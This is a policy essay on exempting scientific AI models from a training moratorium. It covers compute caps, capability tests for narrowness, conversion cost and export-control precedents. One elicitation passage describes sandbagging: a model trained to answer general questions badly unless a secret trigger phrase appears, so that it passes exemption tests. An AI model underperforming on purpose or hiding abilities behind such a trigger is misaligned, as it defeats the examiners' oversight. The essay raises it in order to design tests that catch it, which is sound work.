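One way to build such a model is to continue training a finished language model on scientific data. The 8-billion-parameter NatureLM started as Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Its developers first added new tokens for amino acids, DNA letters and pieces of molecules. These tokens began with random values, and training everything at once could have damaged the model's language ability, so the team trained only the new tokens first and then the whole network. The scientific data came to 143 billion tokens. The team did the same with Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model with 46.7 billion parameters. Performance improved with model size in 18 of 22 task categories.

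*Intern-S1* (Intern-S1 Team, 2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the same approach on a far larger scale. The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on another 5 trillion tokens of text, just over half of them scientific, and then on a mixture of images and text. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 kinds of task. The model handles scientific notation separately from ordinary text, because the letter C can mean carbon in a molecule, a base in DNA or an option in a multiple-choice question. The team reports that Intern-S1 beat the leading commercial models of the time at planning chemical syntheses and predicting reaction conditions.

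The laboratory released a successor, Intern-S1-Pro, on 4 February 2026. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the model uses only some of its trillion parameters at a time. According to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), it has 512 experts and uses eight at once, or about 22 billion parameters. *Intern-S1-Pro* (Intern-S1-Pro Team, 2026) reports a score of 55.5 on SciReasoner, a set of 149 scientific tasks, where the best of four leading general models scored 15.3. The model scored lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro on questions about microscope images, with 63.3 against 69.0.

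### A language model with an added component

Developers can also attach a specialised component to a language model, usually an encoder, which is a network that turns non-text data into lists of numbers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Scientific Large Language Models and Their Applications* describes how an encoder converts a picture into several "visual tokens". These go in front of the text tokens, and the language model processes them all as one sequence.

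Intern-S1-Pro has an encoder for signals that change over time, such as heart recordings and animal calls. The encoder cuts the signal into short pieces, adjusts their length to the sampling rate, and passes a compressed version to the language model, which answers in words. Intern-S1-Pro beat all the general models in the comparison on nine tasks with such signals. Its largest lead was 88.3 to 17.9, and its smallest 65.6 to 64.1. The comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the other models received the signals as text or images and may have had little training on similar data.

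The laboratory's next model, Intern-S2-Preview, has an optional component of another kind. *Intern-S2-Preview* (Intern-S2-Preview Team, 2026) describes a "memory", a small language model trained on one field, which runs beside a general model with 397 billion parameters. Both models assign a probability to every possible next token, and a router blends the two:

final probability = (1 − λ) × general model's probability + λ × memory's probability

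The router chooses a value of λ between 0 and 1 for each token. Its training rewards high values on questions from the memory's field and low values on everything else. Adding a biology memory with 4 billion parameters raised the average score on a set of biology tasks from 56.92 to 60.32 without changing the general model's weights.

### One model for text and scientific sequences

A third approach is to train a new model on text and scientific data from the start. An early example is Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model from Meta. *Galactica* (2022) describes the training data as 106 billion tokens of papers, textbooks, encyclopedias, protein sequences and chemical formulae. About 90% of the data was text, according to *NatureLM*.

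The smallest NatureLM, with 1 billion parameters, was also trained from scratch, first on 300 billion tokens of ordinary text and then on the scientific data. After further training on chemical reactions, it was about as good as a specialised program at predicting which ingredients could produce a given molecule. Its first suggestion was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the specialised program.

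*MolChord* (2025), a paper on drug design, reproduces this small model and describes its vocabulary. Of the 129,687 tokens, 128,256 are general-purpose tokens from Llama 3, and 1,431 are for proteins, molecules and the markers around them. A rule that permitted only proteins and molecules as outputs would therefore exclude the model, even if its users never asked it for anything else.

### How much training is added?

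The rule of thumb for compute gives the figures below. For a model with experts, it counts only the parameters that each token uses.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Further tokens | Further training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureLM, 8B version | 8 billion | 143 billion | 6.9 × 10^21 |
| Intern-S1 | 28 billion | 5 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 22 billion | 6 trillion | 7.9 × 10^23 |

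The MIRI draft caps further training at 10^23 FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter NatureLM is far enough below that cap that its developers would not need approval. The Mixtral version might need approval but would not exceed the cap, because it used at most 4 × 10^22 FLOP for one pass through the data, even if every parameter was active for every token.

Intern-S1 exceeded the cap about eightfold. Six billion of its 28 billion parameters belong to an image encoder that is not used for plain text, and excluding them lowers the estimate to 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The model's reinforcement learning would add to either estimate.

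The cap still leaves a lot of room for science. At Intern-S1's size, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 600 billion tokens, four times NatureLM's entire scientific data set. The cap would rule out training a model that size on trillions of tokens, as the Intern-S1 team chose to do.

The rule is unclear about whether enlarging an existing model and training it further creates a new model. Intern-S1-Pro's developers copied Intern-S1's experts until the network was about four times as large, then continued training. If the continued training counts as further training of Intern-S1, it exceeds the cap about eightfold. If the enlarged network counts as a new model, the run is below the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and could go ahead with approval. It is sensible to treat any run that starts from existing weights as further training, however much the developer enlarges the network, and a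 treaty should make this explicit.

### What happens to general ability?

Intern-S1 scored higher than its starting model on all four general tests of text for which its developers give both results.

| Test | Qwen3-235B | Intern-S1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 subjects) | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.1 | 77.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 81.5 | 86.0 |
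| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 85.0 | 86.7 |

These gains show that a model can be trained on trillions of tokens of science without becoming narrower. They don't show that the scientific data made the model better in general, because almost half of the new text was not scientific, and the reinforcement learning included logic puzzles, mathematics and practice at following instructions. The largest gain was on a science test, and the gain in mathematics was between one and two problems out of 30. Intern-S1-Pro improved further, to 86.6 on MMLU-Pro and 93.1 on the mathematics test. On GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that require searching the web, it scored 77.4, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 71.1. It was well behind GPT-5.2 at programming, with 74.3 against 87.7.

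The largest version of NatureLM did worse on everyday requests than the original Mixtral, the model it was built on. When GPT-4 judged which model's answer was better, NatureLM won 25.2% of the time, or 31.8% after a correction for answer length. An equally good model would win about half the time. NatureLM's developers suggest that the training data contained too much scientific material. They were not trying to make the model narrower, and had included general instructions in the final training stage to preserve its language ability.

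A low score on this test does not prove the underlying abilities are gone. NatureLM may have kept much of what Mixtral knew but become worse at giving the kind of answer people like, which a little fine-tuning might fix. It could still explain the advantages of different gene-editing tools in fluent English.

Most developers would like to prevent such losses of general ability. The Intern-S1-Pro team found that mixing scientific and general data can worsen a model's reasoning, and reduced the problem by prefixing each kind of data with different instructions during training. The Intern-S2-Preview team kept the general model frozen because changing its weights for one field might harm its other abilities. So a treaty can't assume that scientific training makes a language model safer or less general, because the result depends on the data mix and on what the developer does afterwards.

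### Three ways to class them

A treaty could class a combined system by its most general component, by the training its developer added, or by its tested ability. The choice matters only for training runs large enough to need permission, so a chemist working with NatureLM's 8-billion-parameter version could proceed under any of the three rules.

| System | By most general component | By added training | By tested ability |
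|---|---|---|---|
| NatureLM, Mixtral version | General-purpose | Probably specialised | Less able than Mixtral on everyday requests |
| Intern-S1 | General-purpose | General-purpose, because almost half the new text is not scientific | General-purpose, with higher scores than its starting model |
| Intern-S2-Preview with a biology memory | General-purpose | Specialised | Should match the general model outside biology, if the router works well |
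| Galactica | General-purpose | General-purpose, because all of its training counts | Unknown without tests, and has no starting model for comparison |

Classing a system by its most general component is the easiest policy to enforce, because inspectors can check before a run begins which weights it starts from and which parts the finished system will contain. A developer could not hide a general language model behind a scientific purpose. But the policy treats the biology memory as part of a general-purpose system, even though the general model already exists and the memory doesn't change it. This may hinder biologists little, since a memory with 4 billion parameters could train on about 400 billion tokens before anyone needed approval.

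Scher and colleagues would leave current models in use under a moratorium, so it makes sense to class a model by what its added training contributes. But "scientific" data can add a lot of general ability. The six fields that the Intern-S1 team selected include mathematics and physics, which are standard material for teaching models to reason. The Intern-S1-Pro team also used a strong general model to write out chains of reasoning for scientific problems that originally had only short answers. *Intern-S1* presents its model as a step towards artificial general intelligence.

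The label is also hard to check. When the Intern-S1 team searched web data for text in their chosen fields, only about 2% of what they found was in the intended field. Careful filtering raised the share to about half, according to human reviewers. A laboratory could therefore declare a trillion tokens of chemistry in good faith and still train on a lot of other text.

The amount of added compute also doesn't show how much a model has gained. If Qwen3-235B learned from as much data as its smaller relative Qwen3-14B, it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Intern-S1's further training added around a sixth of that. This is below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models, yet the model's scores rose on every general test in the table. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, the notes for a smaller 35-billion-parameter version, describes an attempt to improve a model with more varied and difficult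 scientific tasks rather than only adding parameters and data.

Of the ways to class these models, tested ability is closest to what a moratorium is meant to limit. Officials could compare the trained model with its starting model and allow the run if general ability had not improved. NatureLM would probably pass and Intern-S1 would fail. But officials would get the result only after training, and it would be only as reliable as the tests. They could reduce the delay by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and stopping the run if general scores rose. A model trained from scratch, such as Galactica, has no starting model, so officials would need a fixed limit on general ability.

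The policies can also be combined. For a model trained from scratch, classing it by its most general component is safest, because any general ability it gains is new. For an existing model, a fixed cap on added compute already lets scientists adapt it with little compute. A laboratory that wanted to exceed the cap could apply for a carve-out, provided that checkpoints showed no gain in general ability. Intern-S1 would not qualify under such a rule, because it was a better general-purpose model than the one its developers started with, and a moratorium is meant to stop people from making such models. Its developers could reasonably object that they had also built a useful scientific tool.

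### Does text improve the science?

The best evidence for the scientists comes from the Intern-S1-Pro team, who compared their model with Biology-Instruction, a specialised biology model, on 21 tasks. Both models learned from the same underlying biological data. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher on 17 of the tasks and averaged 52.45, against 39.24 for the specialised model. On one task, predicting how brightly a protein glows, it scored 78.14 against 2.57. The team concludes that a large general model can learn more from specialised data than a specialised model can.

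This advantage is real, but it's weak evidence that the text caused it. Intern-S1-Pro is very large, and its team credits the model's size as well as its general reasoning. The specialist's training data also contained text, which the team rewrote to be more fluent for their own model, so both models handle language. Without two of the tasks, Intern-S1-Pro's lead falls from 13.2 points to 7.8. In sorting RNA molecules into families, the specialist scored 63.09 and Intern-S1-Pro scored 34.50.

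The NatureLM team trained versions of the model with and without general text instructions in the final stage and compared them on eight scientific tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the version without the instructions did better on five of the eight. At 8 billion, including them did no harm. Every version had already learned from text in earlier stages, so the test can't show how a model trained without text would have done. It does suggest that training on general conversation is not what makes these models good at science.

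The same team also compared the 8-billion-parameter NatureLM with a version of Llama 3 trained on the same instructions but not on the 143 billion tokens of scientific data. NatureLM did better on every task. A treaty that allowed only brief fine-tuning of language models would therefore leave science with weaker models, though NatureLM's own training was still small enough to need no approval.

### The case for text-free versions

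A treaty could avoid classing combined models by requiring scientists to build a version without text whenever a training run is above the limits. Inspectors could then check the training data and outputs directly, and nobody would have to judge how general a chemistry assistant is.

Scientific models that don't handle language are often better at prediction than those that do. The NatureLM team compared their models with specialist DNA models at finding promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Nucleotide Transformer, with only 2.5 billion parameters, scored 0.881 and the largest NatureLM scored 0.835. At finding the sites where regulatory proteins bind, the DNA model DNABERT-2 scored 0.701 and NatureLM scored 0.560. Specialist models were also better at predicting whether a molecule is toxic or can enter the brain. NatureLM did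 better on some tasks, such as predicting whether a protein is stable, where it scored 0.723 and a specialist protein model scored 0.583.

How disruptive a text-free requirement would be depends on how the developers built the model. Galactica would lose about nine tenths of its training data. The two larger NatureLM models started from language models, so their developers would have to retrain them from random weights. Even an encoder that can be separated from the language model may have learned from text. Intern-S1-Pro's image encoder, for example, was trained on about 300 million captioned pictures. Intern-S2-Preview forecasts numbers with a separate module, which is more accurate than writing them out as text, but the module takes information from the language model and would need retraining without it.

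Scientists would also lose the ability to describe what they want in words. They could recover some of this ability by having an existing language model call the text-free model as a separate tool, though that raises other problems. They could not easily recover knowledge that is in papers but missing from the sequences, and this is the strongest reason to allow text in some large training runs.

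Researchers could measure how much that knowledge helps by training two models of equal size on the same scientific data, one with text and one without. At the scale of NatureLM's 8-billion-parameter version, the run without text would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which the MIRI draft would allow without approval. The run with text could include another 60 billion tokens of scientific papers and still need no approval. Officials could ask for such a comparison before allowing text in a larger run. The results might not apply to much bigger models, since the effect of text instructions on NatureLM differed between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but they would be better evidence than anyone has now.

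## Can testing show that a model is narrow?

A moratorium aims to limit what AI models can do, so testing a model's abilities seems the most direct way to decide whether it deserves an exemption. The test would have to show that the model lacks broad ability. One good performance on an ordinary benchmark is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a bad performance may only mean that the examiner asked the wrong questions or asked them badly.

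Random sampling can support a limited claim about what a model cannot do. If a model fails all of 300 questions drawn at random from a large collection, an examiner can be 95% confident that it would succeed at no more than about 1% of that collection. The result does not apply to other kinds of question, or to the same questions reworded.

### When could examiners test?

Examiners could test checkpoints during the main training run or the finished model afterwards. To get a result before the run starts, they would have to test a small pilot version, which is weak evidence about the full model because larger models tend to be more capable.

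A small pilot may understate the full model's general ability. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, includes results for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. The version with 11 billion parameters averaged 2.63 on a scale of general ability, and the 90-billion version averaged 3.63. A pilot that used 1% of the planned compute would have about a tenth of the parameters if the developer shrank the model and its data by the same factor. So a pilot for the 90-billion model might have scored about a point lower than the full model. Examiners could run several pilots and extrapolate from the trend, although new abilities sometimes appear without warning.

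Examiners with access to checkpoints could test the real model partway through training and stop a run early, though the stopped model would still have whatever general ability it had gained. If the model fails only once it is finished, the developer has already made what the treaty forbids, and inspectors can do little except lock up the weights or have the developer delete them.

### Scales of ability

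The scale that Burden and colleagues used comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which sets out 18 scales for rating how demanding a question is. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, since getting ten easy sums right is harder than getting one right.

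A language model then rated 16,108 test questions on every scale, from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. In one classic question, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. That question might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a reasoning ability of 2 will probably fail a question that needs level 4 reasoning, however good it is at everything else. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the 2026 *Nature* version of the study, reports that comparing a model's abilities with the levels a task needs predicts whether the model will succeed at unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o.

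Burden and colleagues use these scales to ask whether a model is general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. They keep four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They then average a model's scores.

| Language model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 |
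| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 4.13 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |

They recommend no fixed cut-off, but suggest that an average of 4.0 matches what most people mean by a general-purpose model, and give GPT-4o as an example. However, GPT-4o averages 3.90, so a moratorium with a strict cut-off at 4.0 would exempt both it and the largest Llama, which are plainly general models.

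An exemption would need a cut-off much lower than 4.0. Burden and colleagues propose recalibrating the levels so that, for instance, one person in 1,000 can do a level 3 task. A model that scored 3 in every domain would then outperform nearly everyone in all of them and still fall below 4.0. Even a cut-off of 1.0 would exempt davinci-002, an older OpenAI model that can write text on almost any subject.

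### Comparing a model with a person

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, at up to 10% each. GPT-5 scored 57% in total. It earned full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, 9% for general knowledge, 7% for reasoning about new problems and 6% for hearing. It earned 4% each for vision, working memory and recall, 3% for speed, and nothing for storing new long-term memories.

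GPT-4's total was 27%, with zeros for four of the ten abilities, including vision and hearing. It was still a general-purpose model by any ordinary standard, so a low total on this test does not mean that a model is narrow. A speech transcriber could earn part of the 10% for hearing, and a protein structure predictor would presumably score zero, since none of the ten abilities involves proteins. A cut-off around 10% might therefore separate these specialised systems from GPT-4. But Hendrycks and colleagues provide tasks for people to assess by hand, not a fixed set of questions, so two teams of examiners could reach different totals.

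Newer proposals differ mostly in how finely they divide the scale. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) marks each domain 0, 0.5 or 1 and combines the marks into a score between 0 and 1. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Level 2 means mastery of closely related tasks, such as board games, and level 5 means mastery of every human cognitive task. An exemption could cover systems up to level 2, if examiners could agree on which tasks are closely related. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats intelligence as continuous and many-sided, which suggests any cut-off will be a policy choice.

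*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) has a definition that makes the difficulty plain. In words, it is:

generality = average performance on tasks drawn from a chosen collection, within a fixed budget of resources

A model's score can change with the set of test tasks or the testing budget. A treaty would have to specify both, because a developer who chose the tasks could make almost any model look narrow.

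### Models that cannot take the test

A weather model takes in temperatures and pressures and returns more of them, so it cannot be tested with questions. Burden and colleagues account for this in their four-step protocol. Examiners first define exactly what they are testing, including any tools the model may use. They then exclude models that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks, so a weather model is classed as not general-purpose at this step. The remaining models take the tests for each domain, and examiners combine the scores in the last step.

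That is the right answer for a weather model, but the rule depends on a model's inputs and outputs, not on what its weights contain. The hypothetical network trained on the whole web to return only relevance scores would also drop out at the second step, despite what it had learned from text.

The genome model Evo 2 might not drop out, because the protocol accepts worked examples as instructions. Breslow and colleagues used such examples to test it on 100 hidden rules built from 30 basic operations. In every trial they randomly chose which letters stood for 0 and 1, so Evo 2 could not rely on memorised sequences.

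This covers only one of the four domains, learning and abstraction. Breslow and colleagues decided against translating existing language tests into DNA, because a model is at a disadvantage when material is in a form unnatural to it. If Evo 2 failed a translated reading test, examiners would not know whether it lacked the ability or the translation had hidden it.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to bring out abilities that a model has but does not show at first. Examiners can reword the instructions, add worked examples, let the model reason step by step, give it a calculator or web search, or fine-tune it briefly. Failing to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it unless examiners have tried hard to elicit it. For instance, an examiner who gave Evo 2 only one example of each hidden rule would have concluded that it could not learn rules.

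The scores of the two older OpenAI models also suggest that a base model can look much less able than the assistant a developer could make from it. Davinci-002 is a base model, trained to continue text but not fine-tuned to follow instructions, and it scored 0.90. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 2.30. The models differ in other ways too, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap.

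Burden and colleagues recommend giving every model the same prompt format and tools, which makes comparisons fair. A treaty body should care less about fairness and let examiners use whatever prompts and tools work, counting the best result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves open whether prompted performance is enough. It should be enough when deciding on an exemption, since anyone who gets hold of a model can prompt it carefully.

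The difficulty of the questions also matters. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on easy reasoning tests and below 15% on hard ones. A test with only hard questions would let a mediocre but broad model pass as narrow, so examiners should ask easy questions on many subjects.

Some developers will also want a low score. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging, and Burden and colleagues suggest preventing it with controlled test environments that have restricted access. This would stop a developer from preparing a model for particular questions, but the developer could still train it to answer all general questions badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, which examiners would be unlikely to guess. Brief fine-tuning on general questions is more likely to expose this, because the model has already learned the answers.

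### Conversion cost

Even if a model isn't hiding any general abilities, it may need only a little more training to acquire them. Sanders and Casar relied on a similar idea in the early summary of their bill, which covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities across many domains. They did not define "easily", but it could be measured by the least further training, in FLOP, that would turn a model into a general-purpose one.

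Examiners could estimate the cost by fine-tuning the model on general text, with new input and output layers if necessary, and testing it as training went on. They would need a comparison, because enough text will turn even a network with random weights into a language model. The useful figure is the head start that the earlier training provides:

head start = compute to reach a set score from scratch ÷ compute to reach it from the declared model

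A head start of 1 means that the earlier training was no help.

Chiang and Lee's English tasks give a small-scale comparison of this kind. On a test of whether two sentences have similar meanings, the model trained on proteins scored 0.16 and the one with no earlier training scored 0.17. The model trained on meaningless nested sequences scored 0.76, the same as the model trained on English. When Chiang and Lee first adapted the word embeddings and output layer to English, most scores rose only slightly.

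The later experiments with cellular automata found a modest head start, with models learning language up to 1.6 times as fast. But neither team measured how much compute it takes to reach a set level of general ability. Treaty drafters would need that figure for models the size of Evo 2.

An experiment can prove that conversion is cheap by finding a cheap method, but failing to find one does not prove that conversion is expensive, because someone else may succeed. A companion study for the Joint Research Centre, on when a modified model counts as a new one, reports no known technique for limiting in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and describes one as unlikely to appear soon.

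Conversion would probably take less compute over time, too. If it followed the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^23 FLOP to convert today would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in three years, an amount the MIRI draft would allow without permission. If the developer had published the weights in the meantime, nobody could recall them.

### A possible protocol

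The steps below combine direct testing with a conversion test. The pass marks are hypothetical, and a treaty body would have to calibrate them on models whose abilities researchers already know well.

1. The developer declares the model's field and trains two pilots, with 0.1% and 1% of the planned compute, on samples of the planned data.
2. Examiners ask each pilot easy questions from all four domains, in any form it can accept, leaving out the declared field. They spend a fixed budget on elicitation and count the best result. To pass, a pilot must average below 0.5.
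3. Examiners fine-tune each pilot on general text, then compare it with the best model they can train from scratch with the same compute. To pass, the pilot must lead by no more than 0.25 points.
4. If both pilots pass, the main run begins. Examiners repeat the tests on checkpoints a tenth and a third of the way through, and on the finished model.
5. A failure pauses the run while the developer responds. A pass expires after two years, because elicitation and conversion methods improve.

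The mark of 0.5 is just below the score of babbage-002, the weakest language model in the table. A mark tied to a named model would be more durable than a fixed number, since examiners could rerun that model whenever they changed the questions. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to set a threshold this way, but for identifying the most capable models.

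Examiners could reasonably fine-tune the finished model with 10^22 FLOP, because under the MIRI draft anyone may use that much without approval. They should compare the result with the best model they can train from scratch, whatever its size, because a rule-breaker would choose whichever route gave the better result. If fine-tuning did produce a general-purpose model, the examiners would have to guard or delete it.

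A weather model would pass step 2 by default, so only step 3 would really test it, and it would probably pass that too. The web-trained network that returns relevance scores would also pass step 2 but should fail step 3 by a wide margin. A theorem prover like AlphaProof, whose training began with code and mathematical text, could fail either step.

If the training run starts from an existing general-purpose model, examiners should compare its scores before and after. The Joint Research Centre's companion study suggests adding up the score differences across domains or taking the largest. Both methods count a loss as much as a gain, so a chemistry model that got worse at everything else would look greatly changed. An exemption test should count only gains.

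### False passes and false failures

Suppose 200 developers apply for exemptions, 190 for narrow models and 10 for general ones, and the test misclassifies each kind 10% of the time.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 190 narrow models | 171 | 19 |
| 10 general models | 1 | 9 |

About two thirds of the models that fail are actually narrow, because narrow models far outnumber general ones. Only one of the 172 models that pass is general, but that model could defeat the purpose of the moratorium if it is very large.

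Retesting reduces one type of error but increases the other. If every model that failed could try once more, and the errors were independent, only about two narrow models would still fail, but about two general ones would pass. If every model had to pass twice, the expected number of general models that passed would drop to 0.1, but 36 narrow models would fail.

The errors would probably not be independent, since abilities that are hard to bring out in one test will be hard to bring out in the next. The 10% error rate is also an assumption. Microsoft's figure of 88% measures success at individual tasks, so it can't be used as an error rate for classifying whole models. A developer who trains a model to fail general questions may succeed far more than one time in ten. If all ten general models came from developers who tried this, and half of the attempts worked, five models would pass as narrow.

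### Is testing good enough for a treaty?

Sceptics can quote Zhou and colleagues, who design these tests and wrote that "the science of evaluation had not yet digested the pace of general-purpose AI", according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Burden and colleagues designed their approach to stay relevant for about two years, while a moratorium might last for decades. They illustrated it with 15 language models and no scientific models. If a laboratory failed a test, its government could dispute the choice of questions or the way the testers elicited the model's abilities, but would find it much harder to dispute a count of chips.

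I'd put less weight on the pace of AI than on the other objections.

Rapid AI progress is mainly a problem for tests of the strongest models. OpenAI o1 already averages 5.33 on scales whose highest defined level is "5 or more", so ranking its successors will get harder. An exemption test avoids this problem because it needs only the lowest levels of the scales, and an easy question about history or arithmetic will still be easy in 20 years.

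The lack of tests for scientific models is more serious, and a good reason not to grant an exemption on test results alone. Testing can still support a rule about training data and outputs. If data inspection missed one general model in ten, and testing independently missed one in ten, only one in a hundred would get past both. A failed test could lead to a closer look at the data instead of an immediate ban. Most of the 19 narrow models that wrongly failed would then be delayed by weeks rather than abandoned.

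A conversion test could also catch what inspectors missed in the training data. English text spelled out in DNA letters, for example, might pass for an ordinary genome archive. But a model trained on it would probably learn ordinary English much faster than a model trained on real genomes, which would give inspectors a reason to recheck the data.

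## What do export control lists teach about defining exempt AI?

Inspectors who check data or test models need written definitions. Governments have decades of practice at writing them for export control lists, which describe the goods that a company may not send abroad without a licence. Many of these goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civil and military uses. Drafters must describe a dangerous product precisely enough for a customs officer to recognise it, without also covering similar harmless products.

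The best-known list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that includes the United States and Russia but not China. Its members agree on the list and then put it into their own laws. The date they do so varies by country, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page.

Anyone may export a product that is missing from a control list, so gaps in the list let dangerous goods through. A moratorium with a list of exempt models would instead ban every large model missing from the list, which would stop any harmless research the list failed to cover.

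### How an entry is built

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) sorts dual-use goods into nine categories, including electronics, computers and navigation. It then divides each category into lettered groups by type of item: A for systems and components, B for production and test equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technical know-how.

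Entry 1.A.2, for example, covers composite materials. A carbon-fibre composite with a metal or carbon base needs a licence if the fibre's specific modulus (stiffness relative to weight) exceeds 10.15 × 10^6 metres and its specific tensile strength exceeds 17.7 × 10^4 metres. One note below the entry exempts patches for repairing civil aircraft if they are made of carbon fibre in epoxy resin, measure no more than 1 square metre, and meet limits on length and width. Another exempts semi-finished items "specially designed" for purely civilian use in sports, cars, machine tools or medicine.

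An official can check whether the aircraft patch is exempt by measuring it. "Specially designed" is harder to apply because it depends on what the maker designed the item to do. But it can exempt products that no list of measurements would cover, such as a new kind of tennis racket.

The drafters also warned exporters, in a note on metals, not to evade the controls by passing off raw or half-finished metal as a finished product. An exemption for AI would need a similar clause, because a developer has far more to gain from a false label than a metal dealer does.

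These entries rely on properties that can be tested in the item itself, an approach that does not transfer well to AI. A laboratory can stretch a sample of carbon fibre to measure its strength, but nobody can reliably work out from a model's weights what data the developer used. An entry for a narrow model would have to set conditions on how the developer made it, and only inspectors with access to the training run could check those conditions.

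### Measuring computers and chips

Wassenaar's computer entry uses a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance:

adjusted peak performance = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + …

Each R is one processor's top speed, in trillions of operations per second on numbers at least 64 bits long. Each W is a weight, 0.9 for vector processors (which apply one instruction to many numbers at once) and 0.3 for others. A machine with 100 vector processors that each perform 0.5 trillion operations per second would score 45 weighted teraflops.

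Under a December 2005 agreement, this measure replaced an older one counted in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, brought the change into US law with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The newer formula suits physics simulations, which often need 64-bit numbers. But AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so a computer can be much better at training models than its score suggests.

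The US entry for AI chips corrects for this by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The A100's 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second give it a score of 4,992. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the top tier of controls covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip that scores at least 1,600 if its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92.

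The density rule makes it harder to escape export controls by splitting a chip. Suppose a chip scores 5,000 and measures 800 square millimetres, so its density is 6.25. Each half would score 2,500, but its density would still be 6.25, so both halves would remain controlled. The MIRI draft could use a similar rule for further training split into several runs.

Like training compute, these figures are precise but measure only power. Export controls are therefore good examples of how to set a compute limit, but they help much less in deciding which large models should be allowed to exceed it.

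### The missile line

The Missile Technology Control Regime, another group of exporting states, applies its strictest controls to complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) combines this regime's controls with those of Wassenaar and other groups.

The missile line depends on what a rocket could do. A rocket for launching weather satellites falls under the same heading as a ballistic missile because its owner could put a warhead on it. Officials also consider the trade-off between weight and distance, so if a rocket carries 400 kilograms for 500 kilometres, they ask whether it could carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

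A conversion test would apply the same idea to AI models. Its results would be less certain, because engineers can calculate a rocket's range from its fuel and mass, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the resources needed to convert a model.

### How cryptography entries release ordinary products

Almost every phone and bank card uses encryption, so a control list entry that covered all encryption would be unworkable. The US version of Wassenaar's cryptography entry starts with technical limits, such as a secret key longer than 56 bits for common kinds of encryption. The second test is the product's primary function. The entry covers products whose primary function is information security, as well as computers and networking equipment, unless a note exempts them.

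Export controls on encryption usually exempt products whose primary function is something else. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an exercise bike with a built-in web browser. Secure browsing is not the bike's primary function, and the browser would also be exempt if sold separately. The exemption depends on both facts, so a controlled encryption device would still be controlled if someone attached it to an exercise bike.

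This rule is the most useful precedent for systems that combine narrow and general parts. Under a similar rule, a hospital scanner containing a large language model would be exempt only if the language model was exempt by itself, regardless of the scanner's medical purpose.

Other notes release encryption equipment "specially designed and limited" for banking. The word "limited" means the product must be restricted in what it can do, as well as designed for banking. A note on connected industrial devices goes further. One way for a device to qualify is to secure only readings, such as temperature or pressure, that its user cannot change. The user must also be unable to change the encryption easily. An exemption for weather models would need similar conditions.

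Encryption products sold on the mass market can also qualify for looser controls. This makes sense for exports because a licence does little good when a foreign buyer can get the same program in a shop. The same rule would be bad for a moratorium because it could exempt general-purpose chatbots, which are among the most widely sold AI products.

### Keeping the numbers up to date

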